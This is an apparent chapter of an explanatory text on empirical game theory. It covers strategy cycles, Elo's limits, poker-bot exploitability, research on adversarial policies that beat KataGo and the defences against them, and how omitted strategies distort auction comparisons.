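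Stopping at a round limit also leaves the regret of the final profile unknown unless the analyst tests it. The last responses added were responses to the previous equilibrium, and the new equilibrium may have higher regret. The test is to compute one more exact best response for each player. If no player gains by switching, the profile is an equilibrium of the full game, regardless of how the strategies were chosen. If any player gains, the analyst can report the regret or return to whichever earlier profile had the lowest regret.

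An analyst who stops at a time limit can make the same claims about the last profile they finished testing. With exact responses, that profile's measured regret is still valid even if the run ended early. With learned responses, "no improvement after a week" could describe hundreds of short training runs or two long ones, on fast machines or slow ones. The analyst therefore needs to report the training budget, as for any failed search, and any training run that the deadline cut short.

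## Strategies that beat one another in circles

Double oracle keeps every strategy it finds. Many game-playing programs instead learn by *self-play*, training each new version only against the previous one. Self-play can go on forever without improving if the game is *nontransitive*, meaning that some strategies beat one another in a circle. Such circles also make it hard to judge a short list of strategies, because a strategy can look useless or essential depending on which others are listed.

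### Rock, paper, scissors and well

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. If an analyst lists only rock, both players choose rock, and a player who could switch to paper would gain 1. If the analyst lists rock and paper, both players choose paper, and a player who could switch to scissors would gain 1. Adding paper therefore leaves the equilibrium's regret, the most a player could gain by switching to any move, at 1, even though playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest would have a regret of only 1/3. Regret falls to zero only when all three moves are on the list and each player picks them equally often.

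When only rock and paper are listed, rock appears dominated, because paper does better than rock against both. An analyst who deletes rock and later adds scissors will conclude that everyone plays scissors, but a player could then raise their payoff by 1 by playing rock. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) warn in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a strategy that appears dominated could always belong to a circle the analyst has only partly seen.

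A new move can also make an old one useless. A French version of rock-paper-scissors adds a well. Rock and scissors fall into it and lose, while paper covers it and wins. This leaves no reason to play rock, since the well does just as well against paper and scissors and also beats rock.

| Your move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
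| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Well | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Against an opponent who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, the extra move, well, wins two times in three and loses the other time, for an average gain of 1/3. In the new equilibrium, each player mixes paper, scissors and well equally and never plays rock, which would lose 1/3 on average. The analyst of the three-move game found the correct equilibrium for that game, with zero regret. But in that equilibrium players choose rock a third of the time, and once well is available they never do.

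### Skill and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to separate skill from circles in any symmetric two-player zero-sum game. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the payoff to strategy $v$ against strategy $w$, so that $\phi(w,v)=-\phi(v,w)$. Give each strategy a rating $f(v)$ equal to its average payoff against all the strategies. Then

$$\phi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{transitive part}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic part}},$$

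where $c(v,w)$ is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. The average of $c(v,w)$ over all opponents $w$ is zero for every $v$. This is because the ratings themselves average zero, since every win for one strategy is a loss for another, so subtracting $f(v)-f(w)$ removes exactly $v$'s average payoff.

The last column of the table gives the ratings for the four-move game. Scissors has a rating of −1/4 and paper 1/4, so the transitive part of scissors' payoff against paper is −1/2. The full payoff is 1, so the cyclic part is 3/2. Rock and scissors have the same rating, although the equilibrium uses scissors a third of the time and never uses rock. An analyst who ranked the moves by average payoff could not tell which of the two to keep.

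If the cyclic part is zero everywhere, self-play works well. A new version beats the current one exactly when its rating is higher, so it also beats every earlier version. If the transitive part is zero, every strategy has the same average payoff, and a new version that gains against one opponent loses the same amount against others. In rock-paper-scissors, self-play that starts with rock switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and its regret is 1 at every step.

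Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the cyclic case with the *disc game*, in which each strategy is a point on a disc and

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1.$$

The best response to any point except the centre lies on the rim, a quarter-turn clockwise from the opponent. Self-play with exact best responses therefore goes round the rim and returns to where it started after four steps. Self-play with small improvements doesn't settle either, because each one moves the program at right angles to the line from the centre, which takes it slightly further out. The centre ties with every other point, so it is an equilibrium by itself, but self-play that starts near it moves away.

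Self-play can do poorly in these games partly because it discards earlier agents. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several methods on a version of Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent alone. When they kept every agent it produced, the collection slightly outperformed those built by responding to the current equilibrium or to an equal mixture of earlier agents. In a smoother game of the same type, keeping every agent narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

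### Why ratings depend on who plays whom

The split into skill and cycles depends on the weight each opponent gets in the average. If an analyst lists scissors twice in rock-paper-scissors, rock's rating rises from 0 to 1/4 and paper's falls from 0 to −1/4, although the game hasn't changed.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, has a similar problem. It adjusts ratings after each game so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. A lead of 191 points, for example, corresponds to winning 75 percent of the time. Suppose Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Cat and Cat beats Ann, each 75 percent of the time. If all three meet equally often, they should end up with about the same rating. If Ann and Cat never meet, Ann settles 191 points above Bob and 382 above Cat, and the system predicts that Ann would beat Cat 90 percent of the time. If Ann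 and Bob never meet, Bob comes first and Ann last. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves more generally that whenever no single set of ratings fits all the win probabilities, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings.

Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there are no circles. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) considers three players, where A narrowly beats both B and C, and B nearly always beats C. If A wins 55 percent of its games against each opponent and B wins 95 percent of its games against C, A wins fewer games overall than B and so gets a lower rating. Balduzzi and colleagues' formula would also give this game a nonzero cyclic part, so a nonzero cyclic part does not prove that there is a circle.

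### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest among mediocre strategies. It narrows again towards the highest skill levels, where results depend more on skill than on style of play.

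They prove that the length of the circles can grow with the amount of information the players can exchange through their moves while either can still win. If each player can send $n$ bits this way, the game contains a circle of at least $2^n$ strategies, rounded down. Each strategy in the circle has a number, which the player using it encodes in the opening moves while decoding the opponent's. Both players then look up which strategy is supposed to win and play for that result. The Southampton programs in the prisoner's dilemma tournament used their opening moves in a similar way.

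Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a computer to work through completely. A player can send 5.58 bits, which gives a circle of 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player half the board. Each player can fill the 180 points there in any order, which is enough to send at least 1,000 bits. One player then resigns if the lookup table requires it. Go therefore has a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In ten minutes of a video game such as StarCraft or Quake, a player who makes 60 tiny movements a second can send 36,000 bits.

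These circles exist, but they consist of strategies that exchange numbers through their moves for most of the game and then sometimes lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play this way. A long circle also doesn't mean that an equilibrium needs many strategies. Go has no chance or hidden information, so a single strategy exists that never loses a two-game match in which the players swap colours.

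To look for the shape in less contrived strategies, they built payoff tables for eight small board games, such as Connect Four and Go on a 3 by 3 board. Each table had about 1,000 agents. Most searched ahead to different depths or used different random seeds, and some tried to lose. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the table of 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They sorted the strategies in each table into clusters by computing the equilibrium, removing the strategies it used, and repeating the process with the rest. In the four-move game above, the first cluster is paper, scissors and well, and the second is only rock. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle range of skill.

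### How large a population needs to be

The shape suggests a reason to train against many opponents at once. Suppose a game divides into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A program keeps a population of fixed size and replaces one strategy whenever it finds another that beats the whole population. Once the population includes an entire layer, the next strategy must come from a higher layer, because a strategy from the same layer would have to beat itself. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a population as large as the widest layer always improves until it reaches the top. A smaller population is enough if the program starts above the widest part, as it might after learning from human games.

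Suppose a master strategy beats rock, paper and scissors. A program that stores only one strategy at a time may cycle through those three forever, but one that stores all three can add only the master strategy next. Storing any two would also work here, so storing the whole cycle is sufficient but not always necessary.

An analyst can't use the theorem to set the population size for full-sized Go. Go contains a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, and a circle can't cross layers, so the widest layer must hold at least that many. Czarnecki and colleagues say that finding the width generally requires working through the entire game, and they use the theorem to explain why populations help.

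Experiments on the sampled tables offer more practical support. Each experiment started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Populations above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the strongest strategies in nearly every experiment. In the disc game, no population size prevented cycling.

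### What the picture leaves out

The agents in the board games came from a few search algorithms, so we can learn little from the tables about other styles of play. The StarCraft agents are an even less neutral sample, because AlphaStar trained new agents to beat the existing ones. That made the early agents look as if they were trying to lose, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the table mainly reflects how AlphaStar trained its agents.

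They also chose games that people play for enjoyment. Blotto, the disc game and Kuhn poker don't have the shape. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as skill increases, because strong players must randomise over more ways to divide their coins. Someone analysing an auction therefore can't assume that circles become rare among good strategies. Even in Go, researchers have since found attacks that beat superhuman programs but lose to amateurs.

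The spinning-top shape can also arise without any interesting strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues generated random payoffs by adding noise to the difference between two strategies' ratings. When they drew the ratings from a bell curve, they got another spinning top. Most ratings on a bell curve are close to the average, so the middle has the most strategies of nearly equal strength, and noise can make these beat one another in circles. The shape is therefore weak evidence about how real games work, since a sample with many mediocre strategies could produce it by itself.

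### Evidence from human players

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the shape in human play. They collected more than a billion games from two online servers, sampled 120,000 per month from the larger one, and grouped the players into rating bands. They then treated each band as a strategy, computed clusters, and counted circles of three bands. Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, on another gaming site.

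A rating band is a poor stand-in for a strategy because it averages over players with very different styles. Sanjaya and colleagues also had no games for some pairs of bands, so they filled those gaps with the results Elo predicts, which can't form a circle. Such gaps are most likely at the extremes, where few people play, so the method itself may have narrowed the top and bottom.

Chance can create circles among players with middling ratings. If three players are equally strong and each pair plays an odd number of games without draws, there are eight equally likely patterns of who comes out ahead. Two of the eight are circles, so a quarter of such trios will appear to form one. Playing more games doesn't change this unless the players really differ. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that circles may explain why many players get stuck at middling ratings, but finding the most circles at those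 ratings is only weak evidence that they are the cause.

Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the spinning-top study, compared individual players instead of rating bands. Their chess data covered 4.7 million games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. They split the results into components, each wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, and examined the largest. Among pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the largest component was transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

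This result is consistent with the spinning top, which predicts few circles among elite players, and the smaller components may still have contained circles. But the result suggests that an analyst should check whether apparent circles persist with more data before deciding that a game needs a large population.

### Going round, taking too long and never ending

When strategies beat one another in circles, a search for new strategies may never settle. This concern involves three separate claims, each true of some games.

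**A search may cycle because its update rule is poor.** Self-play in rock-paper-scissors is an example. The remedy is to keep old strategies. For example, double oracle starts from rock, adds paper and then scissors, and stops at the equilibrium.

**A search may take impractically long in a finite game.** Double oracle with exact best responses must stop eventually, but Zhang and Sandholm's lower bounds prove that this can take far too long. The delay in their number-picking game doesn't come from circles, because the larger number always wins. The theorem from Zhang and colleagues covers every rule that uses only the payoffs of listed strategies. These results are worst cases in specially built games, so they don't show that a search will take too long in a particular market. The enormous circles in Go don't show this either, because a best response might skip most of a circle.

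**A search may never end if players can always invent another strategy.** Rock, scissors, paper and well, in that order, can begin an endless series in which each new move loses to the one just before it and beats all the earlier ones. For any list of the first three or more moves, the only equilibrium mixes the last three equally. The next move beats two of those and loses to one, so it gains 1/3, and the oldest of the three then drops out, as rock did. The move after that would beat all three and gain 1, so regret in the endless game stays at 1 however long the list becomes. The endless game has no equilibrium, because whatever mixture a player uses, the opponent can choose a move late enough in the series to win almost every time.

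A search can also be useful without ever ending, as in the painting auction, where regret shrinks towards zero as the fractions approach two-thirds. But in the endless version of rock-paper-scissors, stopping later gains nothing.

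## Strong game-playing agents that lose to targeted opponents

A program that wins every tournament it enters can still lose nearly every game to an opponent built to beat it. Suppose ten programs enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament, nine that always choose scissors and one that always chooses rock. Rock wins all nine of its matches, while a program that mixed the three moves equally would only break even against the same field. But anyone who knew the winner's strategy could enter a program that always chooses paper and beat it every time. A tournament score averages results against the programs that entered, and the strategy that does best against the winner may not be among them. For this reason, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, which exploit those opponents'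 quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

Poker and Go programs show how large the gap can be. Their designers put far more work into them than an analyst can put into a typical list of trading strategies, yet some lose heavily to opponents that otherwise play badly.

### Measuring the worst case

In a two-player zero-sum game, the worst case for one player's strategy is its *exploitability*. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. For player 1's strategy $\sigma_1$, this is

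$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1)=\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)-v_2,$$

where $v_2$ is what player 2 would earn in equilibrium. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins 1 every time and the value of the game is 0.

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but it gives up the extra winnings a player could get by targeting a weak opponent. The least exploitable program therefore won't necessarily win a tournament.

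Poker researchers usually measure exploitability in thousandths of a *big blind* per hand, written mBB/h. In two-player Texas hold'em, one player must put a big blind into the pot before seeing any cards, and the other must put in half as much. The players swap positions after each hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mBB in one position and 500 in the other, an average of 750 mBB/h. A program with an exploitability above 750 mBB/h would therefore do better against its worst opponent by folding every hand.

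### When a more detailed poker model makes play worse

Full-sized poker is too large to solve directly, so programmers solve a simplified version, called an *abstraction*. It treats similar hands as identical, allows only a few bet sizes, or both. An abstraction is a restricted game, since a player who can't tell two hands apart can't use a strategy that plays them differently. For years, the team that solved the largest abstraction tended to win the annual computer poker competition, and researchers generally assumed that a more detailed abstraction would produce a stronger strategy.

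In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested this assumption on Leduc poker, which has a deck of two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. The table shows the exploitability of the first player's strategy in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Waugh and colleagues limited the players only while computing the strategy, and always measured its exploitability against an unrestricted opponent.

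| What the first player can tell about its private card | Opponent has the same limits | Opponent has no limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Whether it is a king | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Exactly which card it is | 359.9 | 55.2 |

In all three rows, a player with limits learns only whether the shared card matches its own. When both players have the same limits, letting them tell jacks from queens raises exploitability by about a third, from 272.2 to 359.9. The more detailed game has several equilibria, but even the least exploitable one has an exploitability of 357.7, so the choice among them doesn't explain the increase. Adding bet sizes can also raise exploitability. In a version of Leduc without fixed bets, exploitability was 238.0 when the only bet allowed was all of a player's chips. It rose to 373.3 when both players could also bet the size of the pot, then fell to 94.0 with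 four bet sizes.

Waugh and colleagues use a much smaller zero-sum game to explain the problem. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the table shows what the row player wins.

| Row player's choice | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the analyst lists only B and c, the row player chooses B, which wins at least 5 against any column strategy in the full game. If the analyst adds A, the row player switches to it because it wins 8 against c, the only column strategy listed. But in the full game the column player can answer A with d, which leaves the row player with nothing. The value of the full game is 5⅓, so adding A raises the row player's exploitability from ⅓ to 5⅓.

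The last column of the Leduc table shows that computing the first player's strategy against an unrestricted opponent avoids this problem. More detail for the first player then never raises exploitability, because that player is choosing the best guaranteed payoff from a larger set of strategies. The opponent's limits can matter more than the player's own. Waugh and colleagues computed a strategy for an unrestricted first player against an opponent who knew its own private card exactly but had the usual limit on the shared card. That strategy's exploitability was 491.0, more than twice the 219.3 for a player who couldn't tell what card it had but had prepared for an unrestricted opponent. In full-sized poker, however, giving even one player an unrestricted strategy set usually makes the game too large to solve.

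### A simple opponent for no-limit poker

The exact best-response calculation described earlier is feasible for Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Without fixed bets, the competition version of the game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built a simple opponent called *local best response*, which looks only one action ahead. The program under test has to reveal how it would play each possible hand. At each turn, local best response then does the following:

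1. **Work out what the other program may hold.** At first, every hand that doesn't conflict with the visible cards is equally likely. After each action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hands with which the program would have taken that action.
2. **Estimate the value of calling.** This assumes that nobody bets again, so the only question is how often local best response would win when the players show their cards.
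3. **Estimate the value of each bet.** The program may fold in reply. If it doesn't, the calculation keeps only the hands with which it would have stayed in, and again assumes no more betting.
4. **Choose the action with the highest value,** or fold if none is worth more than zero.

For example, suppose the pot contains 100 chips, there is no bet to call, and local best response has a 40 percent chance of winning. Checking is worth 40 chips. If it bets 100 instead, the other program folds 60 percent of the time. Against the hands that stay in, the chance of winning falls to 25 percent. The bet is worth

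$$0.6\times100+0.4\times(0.25\times200-0.75\times100)=50,$$

so local best response bets.

Local best response plays by the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. Lisý and Bowling tested two programs called Hyperborean, which the University of Alberta had built for earlier competitions, and Slumbot and Act1, which placed second and third in 2016. The table shows how much each one lost, in mBB/h. The "four actions" are folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. In the columns that mention the last two rounds, local best response checks or calls until those rounds.

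| Program | Only fold or call | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than 3,300 mBB/h in at least one column, over four times what it would have lost by always folding. By comparison, the margin in each match among the top three programs in 2016 was under 24 mBB/h. Most of the loss came from treating different hands as identical. The four actions were enough to reveal this weakness, and the Hyperborean programs' abstractions already included all four.

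A larger set of deviations doesn't help if the search uses it badly. In the third numerical column, local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes from the start, but it won less from both Hyperborean programs than when it could only fold or call. It bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, before it has learned much about the other program's hand.

The method failed more seriously against a fifth program, which could tell every hand apart but had a strategy for only the four actions. An exact best response limited to those actions wins 90 mBB/h from this program, but local best response lost 536 mBB/h. That result alone would have revealed no weakness. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mBB/h, because the program handled unfamiliar bets poorly.

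Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to local best response. This suggests that Act1 may be less exploitable, but doesn't prove it, because local best response gives only a lower bound on each program's exploitability. The test was also more demanding than a competition, because it used information about how each program would play every hand, which competition rivals can't get.

### Learning to beat a fixed program

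Local best response relies on features specific to poker, such as a small number of possible hidden hands. In other games, researchers usually freeze the program they want to test, then train an opponent against it. They call the frozen program the *victim* and the trained opponent an *adversary* or *adversarial policy*.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that had learned by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. The adversaries could affect these victims only by moving in the shared environment. They won reliably, even though their movements looked random and uncoordinated. The victims' neural networks responded very differently to them than to normal opponents, which suggests that the unusual movements caused the victims to malfunction. Extra training protected a victim from one adversary, but repeating the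 attack produced another that beat it.

These victims played below human level, so their weaknesses might have been due to a lack of skill. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used a stronger attack that also worked against much better players. The adversary combines learning with search, exploring possible continuations before each move and using the victim's own strategy to predict its replies. In Go, it won 90 percent of games against a version of the program AlphaZero that chose moves without searching ahead, and 65 percent against a version that examined 800 positions per move. The second version was probably at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

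### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations. Its strength depends partly on how many positions, or *visits*, it examines before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo with a method much like that of Timbers and colleagues. Each adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. The adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and eventually versions that searched more deeply.

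The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary took a small corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree to remove hopeless stones like these before counting, but the computer rules in use do not remove them, so KataGo got no points for the territory. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

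Repeating the training against the protected KataGo produced a very different adversary. It leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

This *cyclic* attack also works when KataGo searches. Against the original, unprotected KataGo, the adversary won every game when KataGo didn't search and 97.3 percent when it used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. In 50-game tests, the adversary won 82 percent at one million visits and 72 percent at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer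 hardware, so further search isn't a practical defence. If the two sides play each colour equally often, an equilibrium strategy would win half its games, so the adversary's 97 percent win rate means that KataGo is nearly as exploitable as possible at that setting.

Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. The three therefore form a nontransitive cycle among players of widely different ordinary skill.

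Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs. People can therefore exploit the weakness without a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find, and without unlimited access to the victim's network during play.

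### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started with a cyclic attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47 percent at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second, they alternately trained an adversary and a victim for nine rounds, so that the victim practised against each new attack. In the third, they built a new program around a *vision transformer*, a neural network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's *convolutional* network can. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's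 developer had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

New attacks beat all three defences, although some worked only when the victim did little search. The table shows the main results. The result for the December 2023 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits comes from the team's collection of game records, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

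| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
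| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift* attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to recapture one. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. Training this adversary took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

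The nine-round victim learned to beat the first eight adversaries in its series, usually winning over 95 percent of games with a moderate amount of search. A test against only those adversaries would have made the defence look nearly complete. But the separately trained adversary beat it at 512 visits after training with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the victim. That adversary learned a cyclic attack without ever having seen the earlier victims. To a human, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to answer, but the victim had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common.

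The transformer results count against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their transformer program reaches the level of top human players when it searches heavily, and it won two of three games against professionals. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that always plays a copy of itself gains little from exploring strange positions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training an equally strong program without self-play.

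The defences did make attacks harder. Successful adversaries generally needed more training, and the separately trained one had almost stopped winning by 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may protect it, if someone finds a way to generate those attacks with less computation.

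### Later evidence

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers lost much less often to an existing cyclic adversary. As the earlier defences showed, we can't infer from this how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

Training against many opponents also seems to help. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze programs trained by several methods and trained a new opponent against each. Programs trained against populations of opponents, including some trained with PSRO, were mostly harder to exploit than a program trained in a single-player setting. But each program's new opponent eventually won more than half their games, so none of the programs had reached an equilibrium. A program whose opponent won only slightly more than half would still be fairly close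 to one.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that further self-play made Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, harder to exploit. Opponents trained to beat Solly won about 1 unit per round against it after 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. Solly's weaknesses may have shrunk by that much, or they may have become harder for this kind of opponent to find.

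The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) quotes the Go champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing foolishly on purpose, even after giving them nine stones. Ke's account closely resembles the cyclic attack, including Pelrine's nine-stone win, so it may describe that work rather than provide new evidence. Ke also said that this method would have beaten AlphaGo, which defeated Ke in 2017, but nobody tried it against AlphaGo at the time.

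In a more widely reported match in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin settled a large part of the board early to protect that lead. The match helps to measure how far KataGo is ahead of the best human in ordinary play. It has little to do with KataGo's exploitability, which lets an amateur-level player beat it with the cyclic attack and no head start.

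### Do these losses matter?

**The victims couldn't adapt.** A person who had lost a ring of stones twice would start watching for rings, but a frozen program keeps making the same mistake. Freezing is the right way to measure exploitability, because a best response is by definition a response to a fixed strategy. It also matches how people use most Go programs, which don't learn between games. But it can exaggerate how much an adversary would win over a long contest with an opponent who learns. KataGo's developers updated it between attacks, and each time the attacks largely stopped working until someone trained a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, but they don't test any.

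**Some attacks depended on the rules or on shallow search.** This is a good objection to the passing trick, which needed both a particular scoring rule and a victim with little or no search. The gift attack also becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as hard for humans to learn. The objection is much weaker for the cyclic attack, which works under ordinary play and still won most games at ten million visits. Heavy search would give a defender some protection, but the May 2024 KataGo, even with special training, still lost 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

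**Ordinary opponents may never find the weakness.** Go players used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues attacked it, and as far as the researchers know, nobody exploited either weakness in that time. KataGo's tournament record was therefore a good forecast of its results against people who were simply trying to play well. The poker programs' records were similarly good forecasts for matches against rivals who couldn't inspect their strategies. These forecasts depend on opponents having neither the means nor a reason to look for a weakness. After the adversary's games became public, human players could learn the cyclic attack by studying them, and KataGo's earlier record no longer predicted its results against players who had learned it.

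## When a longer strategy list changes the verdict on a mechanism

Analysts who simulate auctions and markets usually want to know how much the seller will collect, or whether the goods will go to the people who value them most, while poker and Go researchers want to know whether a program can be beaten. The analysts judge a *mechanism*, a set of rules such as an auction format, by its results when the participants play an equilibrium. When the equilibria come from simulated payoffs, Wellman and colleagues call this *empirical mechanism design*. The analyst builds and solves an empirical game for each set of rules, then compares the results. A missing strategy can reverse the comparison even if no participant would gain much by switching to it.

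### Two bidding rules and a 40 percent error

Suppose a seller facing two bidders is choosing between a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, and a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other bidder's bid. Each bidder has a private value that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For the first-price auction, the analyst lists two bidding strategies, "bid 0.7 of value" and "bid 0.9 of value".

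If a bidder with value $v$ offers a fraction $k'$ of it, and the rival offers a fraction $k$ that is at least as large, the bidder wins with probability $k'v/k$ and then makes a profit of $(1-k')v$. The average of $v^2$ is 1/3, so the bidder's average payoff is

$$\frac{(1-k')\,k'}{3k}.$$

If $k'$ is larger than $k$, a bidder with a value above $k/k'$ always wins, and the average becomes

$$\frac{(1-k')\left(3-(k/k')^2\right)}{6}.$$

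The table applies these formulas to the two listed rules and to a third, "bid 0.5 of value", which the analyst left out.

| Own bid | Rival bids 0.5 | Rival bids 0.7 | Rival bids 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.119 | 0.093 |
| 0.7 | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

With only 0.7 and 0.9 on the list, a bidder earns more by choosing 0.7, whichever the other bidder chooses. Both therefore choose 0.7, and each earns 0.100. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller collects $0.7\times 2/3=0.467$.

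In the second-price auction, a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays, so bidders can do no better than to bid their true values. The seller collects the lower of the two values, which averages 0.333. The analyst therefore reports that the first-price auction earns 40 percent more.

When 0.5 is added to the first-price list, it earns the most in every column, so both bidders choose it. Each earns 0.167, and the seller collects $0.5\times 2/3=0.333$. This is also an equilibrium of the full game. Against a rival who bids half their value, a bid of $b\le 0.5$ wins with probability $2b$ and earns $2b(v-b)$ on average, which is highest at $b=v/2$. The two auctions now raise the same revenue, so the 40 percent advantage came entirely from leaving out this rule.

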